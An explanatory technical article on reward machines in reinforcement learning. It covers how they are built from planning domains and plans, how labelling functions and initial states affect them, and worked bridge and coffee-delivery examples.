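# Constructing Reward Machines from Abstract Task Structure in Reinforcement Learning

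## What is a reward machine, and what is it built from?

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It reads high-level events from the environment (such as "the robot has reached the coffee machine"), changes state as the task progresses, and outputs a number at every step. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) revised the definition and added new learning methods.

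Early users wrote reward machines by hand. Since 2019, researchers have also computed them from an abstract description of the task, such as a list of facts and actions, a plan, or a logical formula. Understanding how this works requires a little knowledge of reinforcement learning and automated planning.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩ with states S, actions A, a reward function r(s, a, s′), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ of at most 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The agent does not know p or r beforehand. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return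 for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy.

The reward function r depends only on a single transition, but in many tasks the right reward also depends on what happened earlier. In the office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot moves on a grid and should fetch coffee and then bring it to the office. If the environment state is just the robot's position, r cannot express this task. Stepping into the office should earn 1 if the robot has already been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not, but both cases are the same triple (s, a, s′), so r gives them the same reward. If that reward is 1, the best policy is to walk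 straight to the office without coffee. If it is 0, the robot has no reason to go there at all. Rewarding the coffee cell and the office cell separately doesn't help either, because the robot can collect the office reward first.

Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trace the difficulty to whether the robot is holding coffee, which can't be determined from its current position. What matters is which of the two places, the coffee machine or the office, it went to most recently. A programmer could add a "holding coffee" bit to the environment state, and the reward would then depend only on the current state. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, describe such fixes as task-specific because the next task will need a different bit. A reward machine keeps the extra memory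 outside the environment, in a form that is the same for every task.

### The machine and the product process

Fix a set P of propositions, the high-level facts or events that matter for the task. A labelling function L maps each environment transition (s, a, s′) to a label, which is a set of propositions, and the machine reads one label per step. (In some papers L looks only at the state s′.) A reward machine is then a tuple ⟨U, u₀, Σ, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ in which

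- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts;
- Σ, the alphabet, is the set of labels on which the machine's transitions are defined;
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the next machine state after reading label σ in state u;
- δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward for that transition.

Many definitions add a set of terminal states, which end the episode.

A reward machine that outputs a number on each transition is what automata theory calls a Mealy machine, and Toro Icarte and colleagues call it a *simple* reward machine. Their general version outputs a reward function of (s, a, s′) in each machine state. They needed it for a simulated running robot whose reward included a small penalty for using too much force. The 2018 definition attached rewards to pairs of machine states instead of to a state and a label, and some planning papers still do. The machines below need only a number on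 each transition.

A machine for the coffee task needs three states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (coffee fetched) and a terminal state t. In u₀, a label that contains c, for coffee, moves the machine to u₁ and gives a reward of 0. In u₁, a label that contains o, for office, moves it to t and gives a reward of 1. Any other label leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

The agent still has to learn in some MDP, and the plain environment will no longer do. The solution is the product process, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. Its actions are those of the environment, and its transition probabilities and rewards are

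p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise;

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it gives no further reward. The environment still changes state at random, the machine then updates deterministically, and the reward depends only on the current transition between pairs of environment and machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the combination of environment, labelling function and machine a Markov decision process with a reward machine, or MDPRM, and observe that a policy has the same expected return in an MDPRM as in the product process.

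A three-cell corridor is enough to show this. The office is in cell 1, cell 2 is empty, and the coffee machine is in cell 3. The robot starts in cell 2 and can step left or right.

| Step | Cell | Machine state | Action | New cell | Label | New machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | u₀ | left | 1 | {o} | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | u₀ | right | 2 | ∅ | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | u₀ | right | 3 | {c} | u₁ | 0 |
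| 4 | 3 | u₁ | left | 2 | ∅ | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | u₁ | left | 1 | {o} | t | 1 |

Steps 1 and 5 are the same transition in the environment, from cell 2 to cell 1, but they earn different rewards because the machine is in a different state. With γ = 0.9, the episode has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. A robot that went right immediately would finish in three steps, with a return of 0.81. The optimal policy is to go right in ⟨2, u₀⟩ and left in ⟨2, u₁⟩. A policy based only on the cell would have to use the same action, or the same random choice between actions, every time the robot is in cell 2.

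The product process is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm runs on it unchanged, with tables or with neural networks. An algorithm that converges to optimal policies on MDPs in general also does so here, where "optimal" means optimal for the machine's reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for example, relies on this property to apply standard algorithms, including Q-learning and DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as joint forces. The product process has a larger state space than the bare environment. In the corridor, Q-learning has to estimate 12 values (three cells, two non-terminal machine states, two actions) instead of 6.

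### Learning from machine states the agent was not in

In the episode in the table, plain Q-learning changes an estimate only at the last step. With all estimates starting at 0 and α = 0.5, that step raises q for going left in ⟨2, u₁⟩ to 0.5. But the robot had already found in step 1 that going left from cell 2 leads to the office, which it needs to know once it has coffee. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method from Toro Icarte and colleagues, uses that information. After every real step, the algorithm runs the label through every non-terminal machine state and gives the learner one experience for each, with the reward and next machine state that would have followed. In the corridor, CRM therefore sets the value of going left in ⟨2, u₁⟩ to 0.5 after step 1, before the robot has found any coffee.

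CRM needs an off-policy learner, which can learn from behaviour that its own policy didn't produce. Q-learning is off-policy, and with CRM it still converges to an optimal policy because each invented experience follows the true transition probabilities. The 2018 paper described a closely related method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate q-function for each machine state. The two methods make identical updates when the q-values are stored in tables, but with neural networks QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

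How much CRM helps depends on the task. In the experiments that Toro Icarte and colleagues published with the method, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. With CRM, it ran about nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the same learner without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps. In a second task, the robot had to pass a chain of checkpoints and got its bonus only at the last one. CRM helped a little in some runs but was unreliable, because imagining the robot at a different point in the chain seldom produced the bonus any sooner. CRM also takes more computing time. With tables, it makes one update per machine state at every step, and some of these updates are for pairs that can never occur, such as the corridor robot standing in the office while the machine is still in u₁.

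### Facts, actions and plans

The learning algorithms take the reward machine as given, so someone has to decide which states it has and which events move it from one state to another. Automated planning, a much older field than reward machines, has a language for this kind of knowledge.

A planning domain consists of a set of facts, which planners call fluents, and a set of planning actions. A planning state is the set of facts true at one point; every fact outside the set is false. Each planning action is a tuple ⟨pre⁺, pre⁻, eff⁺, eff⁻⟩ of four sets of facts: those that must be true beforehand, those that must be false, those that the action makes true and those that it makes false. The first two are its preconditions, the last two its effects or postconditions. An action is applicable in planning state X when X contains all of pre⁺ and none of pre⁻, and it leads to the planning state

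(X \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺,

that is, X without the facts the action deletes and with the facts it adds. Everything else stays as it was.

A planning task adds an initial planning state and a goal, which lists facts that must be true and facts that must be false at the end. A sequential plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order from the initial state and ends in a goal state. Some of that order is often arbitrary, so a partial-order plan keeps only the ordering constraints that matter. It consists of a collection of action occurrences (the same action may occur more than once) and a relation ≺, where a ≺ b means that a must come before b. A linearisation is any full ordering of the actions that respects those constraints, and every linearisation of a partial-order plan is a sequential plan for the task.

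Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) stress in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* that a domain of this kind can leave out a great deal. It models only approximately what each action changes, and reinforcement learning handles details such as how the robot moves its wheels or how a dropped pen falls from frame to frame.

### The bridge task

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, use an example small enough to work through by hand and rich enough to show where the constructions differ. The environment is CraftWorld, a Minecraft-like grid that Andreas, Klein and Levine introduced in 2017. The agent moves up, down, left and right, picks up raw materials and turns them into objects at workshops. Its task is to make a bridge, and there are two ways to do it. A factory turns wood and iron into an iron bridge; a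 toolshed turns wood and grass into a rope bridge. (In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version of CraftWorld the toolshed turns grass into rope and only the factory makes a bridge. The second kind of bridge is what makes the example interesting.)

The domain has four facts, has-wood, has-iron, has-grass and has-bridge, and five planning actions. None of them has a negative precondition.

| Planning action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
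|---|---|---|---|
| get-wood | nothing | has-wood | nothing |
| get-iron | nothing | has-iron | nothing |
| get-grass | nothing | has-grass | nothing |
| use-factory | has-wood, has-iron | has-bridge | has-wood, has-iron |
| use-toolshed | has-wood, has-grass | has-bridge | has-wood, has-grass |

The initial planning state is ∅, meaning the agent has nothing, and the goal is for has-bridge to be true. After get-wood, the planning state is {has-wood}, and use-factory is not yet applicable because the agent has no iron. After get-iron, the state is {has-wood, has-iron}. Then use-factory deletes both materials and adds the bridge, which leaves {has-bridge}, a goal state. If the agent had also picked up grass, it would end in {has-grass, has-bridge}, which is a goal state too. Facts are only true or false, so having one piece of wood and having two are represented the same way.

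Two partial-order plans solve the task:

- get-wood, get-iron and use-factory, with get-wood ≺ use-factory and get-iron ≺ use-factory;
- get-wood, get-grass and use-toolshed, with get-wood ≺ use-toolshed and get-grass ≺ use-toolshed.

Each has two linearisations, because the agent may gather its two materials in either order. That makes four sequential plans:

1. get-wood, get-iron, use-factory
2. get-iron, get-wood, use-factory
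3. get-wood, get-grass, use-toolshed
4. get-grass, get-wood, use-toolshed

The definition of a plan also allows wasteful sequences, such as fetching grass and then building the iron bridge. The planning algorithm of Varricchione and colleagues does not produce these, because it adds an action only when that action supplies a missing precondition. No single partial-order plan covers both kinds of bridge, since such a plan fixes the agent's actions and leaves only their order open.

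Each planning action stands for a stretch of behaviour rather than a single move in the grid. For example, get-wood is any walk that ends in a cell with wood. Four facts allow only 16 planning states, whereas Varricchione and colleagues trained their agents on maps of 41 by 41 cells, which have 1,681 positions even without counting what the agent is carrying.

### Why people stopped drawing machines by hand

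A machine with three states is easy to draw, but Varricchione and colleagues call drawing one for a task of any complexity "challenging and prone to errors". One of the errors they have in mind is easy to make without noticing. Asked for an iron bridge, most people would draw a chain of wood, then iron, then factory. The machine looks right because every agent that completes the chain builds a bridge. But it omits the rope bridge, and it fixes an order for wood and iron that the task doesn't require. If labels report a pickup only at the moment it happens, an agent that starts next to the iron gets no credit for taking it first and has to come back for it after finding wood.

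Experts also make smaller mistakes. In the office world, the robot must also avoid breaking decorations, and the 2018 paper describes its four-state coffee machine as giving a reward if and only if the robot delivers coffee without breaking any. However, the transition into the rewarded state fires whenever the robot is at the office, whatever else is true. On a map with a decoration in the office cell, the machine would reward the robot even though it broke the decoration. No cell on the paper's map has both, so the error had no effect, and the later paper adds the missing condition "and no decoration".

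In a planning domain, the user writes down what each action requires and does, and a planner finds the possible orderings. This helps most when the tasks change. In CraftWorld, for example, the agent needs a bridge to reach gold. To make getting gold a task, Varricchione and colleagues add one fact, has-gold, and one action, get-gold, with has-bridge as its precondition. The planner then finds the four sequences above with get-gold at the end. Illanes and colleagues call an agent *taskable* when the user can state a goal, such as delivering both coffee and mail, and the system computes the reward function. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues give the same reason for computing a whole team's reward machines from an abstract model of its environment.

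Temporal logic offers another way to build reward machines without drawing them by hand or using planning. It is a formal language for statements such as "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office", which well-known methods translate into automata and then into reward machines. Varricchione and colleagues object that a machine built from an abstract formula may give the learner little information about the task's structure, and that a more informative formula, like a hand-drawn machine, is hard to write and may impose a needless order. The objection has some force, though a planning domain with an unnecessary precondition also imposes a needless order. The advantage of a planning domain is that its author can check each action separately and correct it once for all tasks.

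Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, count two pieces of manual engineering behind a typical reward machine: the automaton and the labelling function that connects it to the environment. A planning domain can replace the manual work on the automaton, but not on the labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) goes further, claiming that without an appropriate labelling function a reward machine cannot represent even a reward that depends only on the current state. This is true of simple reward machines, the kind that most planning-based constructions produce, because their only input is labels. It is too strong for the general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which can output any function of the environment's states with just one machine state.

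## How does the labelling function fix the machine's alphabet and initial state?

A simple reward machine's only input is labels, so it cannot react to anything the labelling function leaves out, and it easily misses anything that was already true before the first label arrived. Papers define the labelling function in at least three ways. The choice of definition can determine whether a machine built from a plan ever gives the agent a reward, even though the definitions seem to differ only in notation.

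### Three kinds of labelling

A *state labelling*, L : S → 2^P, maps each environment state to the set of facts that hold in it, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. After each step, the machine reads L(s′), the label of the new state. Parac and Ardon use state labellings. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) labels the agent's observations instead of the full state, which matters when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

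So far, L has been a *transition labelling*, L : S × A × S → 2^P. It can record events that s′ alone doesn't show, such as the robot pressing a button rather than just standing next to it. Every state labelling is also a transition labelling that ignores s and a.

*Postcondition labelling* is a transition labelling that reports only changes. Varricchione and colleagues define it in their 2026 paper on teams. Each fact p has two literals, p⁺ and p⁻, and Val(p) is the set of environment states in which p is true. Then

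L(s, a, s′) = {p⁺ | s ∉ Val(p) and s′ ∈ Val(p)} ∪ {p⁻ | s ∈ Val(p) and s′ ∉ Val(p)}.

If neither literal of p appears, its truth value has not changed. In the bridge task, the state and postcondition labels look like this:

| What the agent does | State label | Postcondition label |
|---|---|---|
| picks up wood | {has-wood} | {has-wood⁺} |
| walks on | {has-wood} | ∅ |
| picks up iron | {has-wood, has-iron} | {has-iron⁺} |
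| uses the factory | {has-bridge} | {has-bridge⁺, has-wood⁻, has-iron⁻} |

The state label for picking up iron depends on what else the agent is carrying, but the postcondition label does not. Postcondition labels therefore suit machines built from plans, because each planning action has its own single label. The drawback is that a postcondition label marks a fact only once, whereas a state label repeats at every step for as long as the fact holds. That repetition can also cause errors. For example, if a task requires two visits to the coffee machine, a robot that stays in the coffee cell for two steps completes both visits under state labels, whereas only entering the cell counts as a visit under postcondition labels.

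The two kinds carry the same information provided the starting point is known. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the facts that a postcondition label reports as newly true and newly false, then

L(s′) = (L(s) \ P⁻) ∪ P⁺,

which is the update rule for planning states again. The label of the first state, L(s₀), plus all the postcondition labels gives every later state label. Without L(s₀) it can be impossible to tell what the agent has.

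*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* requires the sequence of labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. This requirement is a good test for any labelling. In the coffee task, a labelling that reported only the office would fail, because the labels would not show whether the robot had fetched coffee.

Both columns of the table also assume that has-wood is a property of the environment state, but a bare grid position doesn't contain it. In the 2026 paper, each environment state consists of the agents' coordinates and the set of facts true at that point. This moves some memory back into the environment, as the "holding coffee" bit did, and the machine is then useful only for showing the learner the intermediate steps. *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues,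 2019) avoids this by keeping facts and labels separate. Its labels contain only what the agent perceives on reaching a state, such as the coffee machine, and a function α maps each planning action to its corresponding set of observations. Whether the robot is carrying coffee is a fact in the planning domain and never appears in a label.

### A mismatch in the maximally permissive construction

In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024), Varricchione and colleagues declare a state labelling, L : S → 2^P, and an alphabet made of sets of facts. Their construction needs something else. Its alphabet consists of the postconditions of the actions in the plans, both positive and negative, and on reading a label P the machine computes the next planning state as

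(last(u) \ P⁻) ∪ P⁺,

where last(u) is the planning state it had reached. A state label has no negative literals, so P⁻ would always be empty.

Suppose a programmer implements the declared labelling and treats every fact in a label as a positive literal. When the agent picks up wood, the machine reads {has-wood} and changes state. When the agent then picks up iron, the machine reads {has-wood, has-iron}. No single action has that postcondition, so the label isn't in the alphabet and the machine stays in the same state. At the factory, the agent builds a bridge and the machine reads {has-bridge}. That label isn't in the alphabet either, because the label for use-factory also contains two negative literals, so the machine remains in the state it reached after the agent picked up wood.

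The programmer could instead apply the update formula to every label, even those outside the alphabet. Then {has-bridge} leads to the planning state {has-wood, has-iron, has-bridge}. This state contains the goal, so the episode ends properly, but the state is wrong because the factory used up the materials. If the goal also required the agent to have no wood left, the machine would never register success, because no label could remove has-wood.

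There are two easy repairs. One is to use postcondition labelling, which Varricchione and colleagues evidently intended, since they define it explicitly in the later paper. The other is to keep state labels and take L(s′) itself as the next planning state, with no update formula. The second repair needs a different alphabet, and the two alphabets differ considerably in size.

### How many labels are there?

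With four facts there are 2⁴ = 16 possible state labels in the bridge task. Postcondition labelling has eight literals, which form 2⁸ = 256 sets, and the 2026 paper takes all such sets as the alphabet. But a fact can't become true and become false in the same step. Each fact has three possibilities (newly true, newly false, unchanged), so only 3⁴ = 81 of the 256 labels are consistent. The planning actions produce just five of these:

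- {has-wood⁺}, from get-wood;
- {has-iron⁺}, from get-iron;
- {has-grass⁺}, from get-grass;
- {has-bridge⁺, has-wood⁻, has-iron⁻}, from use-factory;
- {has-bridge⁺, has-wood⁻, has-grass⁻}, from use-toolshed.

These five symbols are the whole alphabet of the maximally permissive machine for the task. The alphabet excludes the empty label, even though the machine reads that label at almost every step, while the agent is just walking.

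Papers use the word "alphabet" differently. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* it is the set of propositions, although the machine reads subsets of that set. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also uses it for the set of propositions, but the labelling function gives exactly one proposition per state, so the machine reads single propositions. This keeps the alphabet small when facts exclude each other, as positions do. Four facts that can hold together, as in the bridge task, would need 16 propositions, one for each combination.

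The count of five also assumes that every effect of a planning action is new. The action lists its effects, whereas postcondition labelling records only changes, so the two differ when an effect already holds. The preconditions of use-factory guarantee that there is wood and iron to consume, but they don't guarantee that has-bridge was false. An agent that builds a second bridge produces {has-wood⁻, has-iron⁻}, which is not the label of any planning action. Similarly, picking up a second piece of wood produces ∅. Someone who writes a domain for this kind of machine should check that each effect of an action changes a proposition's truth value whenever a plan uses the action.

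### Unexpected, simultaneous and shared labels

In the plan-based machines of Illanes and colleagues, a label P moves the machine forward only if P = α(a) for some action a that the plan allows next. Any other label leaves the machine state unchanged, and the maximally permissive machine has the same default. This default makes sense for the empty label and for harmless detours, such as picking up grass on the way to an iron bridge. The team machines in the 2026 paper also use it, except that a label violating a condition the team has to maintain throughout moves the machine permanently into an error state.

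Requiring an exact label match can make the machine fail to register progress when two things happen at once. For example, suppose a machine follows the single plan get-wood, get-iron, use-factory and reads postcondition labels. If the agent picks up wood and iron from the same cell in one step, the label is {has-wood⁺, has-iron⁺}. No action has this label, so the machine stays in its first state even though the agent now has everything it needs for a bridge. Picking up more wood doesn't help, because has-wood is already true.

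A common alternative is to put a logical formula on each transition, as Parac and Ardon do. The machine then takes the transition whenever the label satisfies the formula, whatever else the label contains. For example, a transition with the formula "has-wood⁺" accepts {has-wood⁺, has-iron⁺}. But the machine makes only one transition per label, so it registers the wood and misses the iron. State labels work better here because {has-wood, has-iron} still holds at the next step, so the machine can register the wood first and the iron one step later.

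Using formulas can create ambiguity because two of them can be true at once. In the office machine from the lecture by Alechina and Logan, the robot must fetch coffee and mail in either order without stepping on a decoration. One transition out of the first state requires "coffee and no decoration", and another requires "mail and no decoration". A label with both coffee and mail but no decoration satisfies both formulas, so the machine has two possible next states. This causes no problem if no cell on the map offers both, but the machine itself doesn't guarantee that.

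The reverse problem arises when two actions share a label. In the office world of Illanes and colleagues, visiting the office, delivering coffee, delivering mail and delivering both all produce the same observation, that the robot has reached the office. This is harmless in a sequential plan, where only one action can come next, but a partial-order plan may allow two of these actions next, and the transition rule then no longer defines a function. Illanes and colleagues choose one of the two arbitrarily, since either belongs to a valid linearisation.

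The choice is valid, but the shared label can make the agent take extra steps. Suppose a plan contains both "deliver coffee" and "visit the office", and the robot arrives at the office with coffee. That arrival accomplishes both actions, but the machine marks only one as complete and needs a second office label for the other. With state labels, the robot can get it by bumping into a wall, which keeps it in the office cell for another step, but with postcondition labels it has to leave the office and come back. Separate labels would solve this, but they require a fact such as "coffee delivered", which the robot's position doesn't contain.

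### Where does the machine start?

The simplest choice is a fixed initial state. Illanes and colleagues start the machine at the beginning of the plan, and Varricchione and colleagues start it at the task's initial planning state, which is ∅ for the bridge. In both cases, the machine reads its first label after the agent's first step, so it never reads L(s₀).

In the three-cell corridor, with the office in cell 1 and the coffee machine in cell 3, this costs the robot a little time. Let the robot start in cell 3, right at the coffee machine, and let a wall stop it if it tries to go further right. With γ = 0.9, the best it can do is as follows:

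| Labels and initial state | Shortest successful route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| state labels, fixed u₀ | right (into the wall), left, left | 0.81 |
| postcondition labels, fixed u₀ | left, right, left, left | 0.73 |
| initial state chosen from L(s₀) | left, left | 0.90 |

In the bridge task, the same oversight can leave the agent unrewarded for building the bridge. Suppose the agent starts with wood, and the machine for get-wood, get-iron, use-factory has postcondition labels. When the agent picks up iron, the machine reads {has-iron⁺} but stays in u₀, because only {has-wood⁺} would move it. When the agent then builds a bridge at the factory, the machine reads {has-bridge⁺, has-wood⁻, has-iron⁻}, stays in u₀ again and gives no reward.

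No behaviour earns the reward in this episode, so more training won't help. For has-wood⁺ to occur, the agent must first lose its wood. The only actions that remove wood are use-factory and use-toolshed, and both make has-bridge true. No action makes has-bridge false again, so has-bridge⁺ can't occur after the machine has read has-wood⁺, but the machine's last transition requires it.

The failure is less severe if the label gives the place, as in the work of Illanes and colleagues, because the agent can walk to a cell with wood and trigger the event again. It loses time but not the reward. With state labels and formulas on the transitions, the machine moves on immediately because has-wood is in the first label it reads.

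It is unclear whether the maximally permissive machine would register success here. Its transition rule includes a clause that ends the task whenever the computed planning state satisfies the goal. After {has-iron⁺}, the machine is in the planning state {has-iron}. The factory's label then gives ({has-iron} \ {has-wood, has-iron}) ∪ {has-bridge} = {has-bridge}, which is a goal state, so the rule, taken literally, registers success. However, Varricchione and colleagues explain the clause by saying that the agent has then also completed a linearisation, and here it hasn't. A program that stores only the transitions found in linearisations would get stuck just like the single-plan machine. This problem never arose in their experiments because every restart emptied the agent's inventory, matching the initial planning state ∅.

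The general remedy is to read L(s₀) once, before the first action, and use it as the initial planning state. From {has-wood}, only two sequential plans have no wasted step: get-iron then use-factory, and get-grass then use-toolshed. The machine for these two plans has no transition that depends on has-wood⁺. If the starting inventory varies between episodes, each starting label needs its own machine, or at least its own entry point. The bridge task has at most eight such labels, since the other eight planning states already contain a bridge.

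The 2026 paper includes a version of this for arbitrary starts. Varricchione and colleagues build a machine for every abstract state in which the team might begin, then add an extra state u₀ in front, with a transition into each machine labelled with a description of the corresponding start. An ordinary postcondition label isn't enough to identify the start. For example, an agent that starts with nothing and an agent that starts with wood both produce {has-iron⁺} when they pick up iron. The environment therefore has to emit one special label at the outset that lists which facts are true and which are false.

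When an agent can't observe everything about the start, the initial state is a class of abstract states that look the same to it. The 2026 paper uses an example with three agents and three buttons, where the team must press the yellow, green and red buttons in that order so that one agent can reach a goal. The third agent observes only the green and red buttons. It can't distinguish "no button pressed" from "yellow button pressed", so its machine starts in a state that stands for both, and pressing the yellow button doesn't change the machine's state. Grouping states this way is safe only if the same strategy succeeds from every state in the class, which Varricchione and colleagues require. If an agent building a bridge alone couldn't observe whether it had iron, its plan would have to include get-iron even when it started with iron.

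### How fine should the symbols be?

Someone has to choose the set of facts, which we have treated as fixed so far. Splitting has-wood into has-oak and has-pine would raise the number of state labels in the bridge task from 16 to 32 and the number of consistent postcondition labels from 81 to 243. The extra labels are necessary to state the task if the customer wants an oak bridge, but serve no purpose if either wood would do.

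Azran, Danesh and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer*, call this the *resolution* of a machine. Their example is a robot that has learned to make coffee in a mug and must now make it in a glass. With a single symbol for "coffee is in the cup", both tasks have the same machine. The robot can reuse everything it has learned, but it also earns the full reward for using a glass when someone asks for a mug. A finer machine has separate branches for mug and glass, and gives the reward only for the mug in that case, but too many symbols make a machine slow to process.

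Their method, C-PREP, is meant for an agent that trains on some tasks and then moves to new ones in the same kind of environment. It takes a ready-made function that produces a reward machine for each task, always over the same set of symbols. It then treats the machine as a small deterministic planning problem and computes the best achievable return from each machine state u:

V(u) = max over labels l of [δᵣ(u, l) + γV(δᵤ(u, l))].

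At every step, the agent receives as an extra input a label that would take the machine along a best path. C-PREP also adds γV(u′) − V(u) to each reward. For example, the published coffee machine has four states in a row (boil water, put coffee in the cup, pour the water, done) and a reward of 1 for the last transition. With γ = 0.99, the values of the four states are about 0.98, 0.99, 1 and 0. Each step forward has an adjusted reward of exactly 0, and each step without progress has an adjusted reward of about −0.01.

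Azran and colleagues tested C-PREP on 6 by 6 grids with DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. In one environment, the agent had to visit locations in an order that changed from task to task. One symbol per location was enough to give every order its own machine. In the other three environments, either the walls or the positions of destinations and passengers changed. To tell all of those tasks apart, a machine would need at least one symbol for every cell and would be about as large as the environment. Azran and colleagues instead grouped neighbouring cells into sectors and used one symbol per sector. They estimated that the resulting machines covered only about 25% of the tasks in the simplest of these environments, which has a single destination, and about 6% in the other two.

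The table gives the average return over five runs on new tasks, before any further training on them. "Hint" means the suggested next label. All the agents in the table received adjusted rewards. The last column gives the best result without the hint, from agents that received a full description of the task and, in some cases, the last label the machine had read.

| Environment | Symbols | Hint only | Hint and task description | Best without hint |
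|---|---|---|---|---|
| visit locations in order | one per location | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| passengers, positions vary | one per sector | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| passengers, walls vary | one per sector | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

When the symbols separated all the tasks, the agent needed only the hint, and adding the task description made the results worse. Azran and colleagues suspect that the description was redundant there. With sectors, the agent needed the description because many different tasks shared one machine and the hint didn't identify the current task. The hint still helped in the passenger tasks, which took the most steps of the three sector-based environments. When passenger positions varied, it also cut the average training time to reach a given level of performance by 42% compared with the best alternative. In the simplest environment, it made little difference to training time.

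These results fit the idea that resolution matters, but they don't isolate its effect, because the full-resolution environment also had a different task, different variation between tasks, and a much smaller machine than the passenger task would need at full resolution. A direct test would keep the passenger task and change only the size of the sectors.

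## How is a single plan turned into a reward machine?

A sequential plan is close to an automaton because it is a line of steps with a start and an end. In 2019, Illanes and colleagues turned such plans into reward machines with one state per stage of the plan and a reward of 1 for finishing the plan. Their machine for partial-order plans needs more states because it must record which actions the agent has completed, not just how many.

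### A chain for a sequential plan

Let the plan be [a₀, a₁, …, aₙ], with α(a) the label for planning action a, as before. The machine has states u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₊₁, starts in u₀ and follows two rules:

δᵤ(uᵢ, P) = uᵢ₊₁ if P = α(aᵢ), and uᵢ otherwise;

δᵣ(uᵢ, uⱼ) = 1 if i = n and j = n + 1, and 0 otherwise.

The iron-bridge plan get-wood, get-iron, use-factory has three actions, so its machine has four states. If the labels name places, as they do in the office world of Illanes and colleagues, then {wood} moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, {iron} moves it from u₁ to u₂, and {factory} moves it from u₂ to u₃ and yields the reward.

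The planner uses the actions' preconditions and effects to find a workable order, and the machine keeps only that order. The agent only has to visit the three places in sequence, and the machine never checks that the agent is carrying wood and iron at the factory.

### Subsets for a partial-order plan

For a partial-order plan ⟨A, ≺⟩, each machine state is a set of completed actions. The machine starts in ∅, its possible states are all the subsets of A, and its rules are

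δᵤ(u, P) = u ∪ {a} if P = α(a) for some action a that can come next, and u otherwise;

δᵣ(u, u′) = 1 if u′ = A, and 0 otherwise.

An action a can come next if some linearisation begins with exactly the actions in u, in some order, and continues with a. A program can test this without listing any linearisations by checking that a is not in u and that u contains every action that has to precede a. The episode also has to end when the machine reaches A, because the reward rule, read literally, would give a reward of 1 again for every further step there.

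The iron-bridge plan has three actions, which form eight subsets. The machine can reach only five of them, because use-factory must come after both materials. The table gives the next state for each label, with a dash where the machine stays in its current state.

| Completed actions | {wood} | {iron} | {factory} |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | get-wood | get-iron | – |
| get-wood | – | get-wood, get-iron | – |
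| get-iron | get-wood, get-iron | – | – |
| get-wood, get-iron | – | – | all three, reward 1 |
| all three | end | end | end |

The number of reachable states depends on how much order the plan imposes. The machine Illanes and colleagues drew for delivering both coffee and mail has nine reachable states out of 16, because each item has three stages (not fetched, fetched, delivered) and the two items progress independently, giving 3 × 3 combinations. For a plan to visit four locations in any order, all 16 states are reachable.

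A short corridor illustrates the benefit of the extra states. The agent starts in cell 1, with iron in cell 2, wood in cell 4 and the factory in cell 6. It walks right for five steps and builds a bridge.

| Cell | Label | Chain | Partial-order machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {iron} | u₀ | get-iron |
| 4 | {wood} | u₁ | get-wood, get-iron |
| 6 | {factory} | u₁, no reward | all three, reward 1 |

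The chain gives no reward for this bridge because the agent passed the iron too early. To earn the chain's reward, the agent has to walk to the wood, go back to the iron and then walk to the factory, which takes nine steps. With γ = 0.9, the best return is 0.66 under the partial-order machine and 0.43 under the chain. Neither machine rewards a rope bridge.

### Using the machine to rule out choices

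Illanes and colleagues used hierarchical reinforcement learning instead of running QRM on these machines, because the policies QRM learns are hard to reuse when the goal changes. The agent then learns at two levels. The lower level consists of *options*, each a policy with a stopping condition, such as "walk until you reach wood". At the upper level, a *meta-controller* picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and then picks another.

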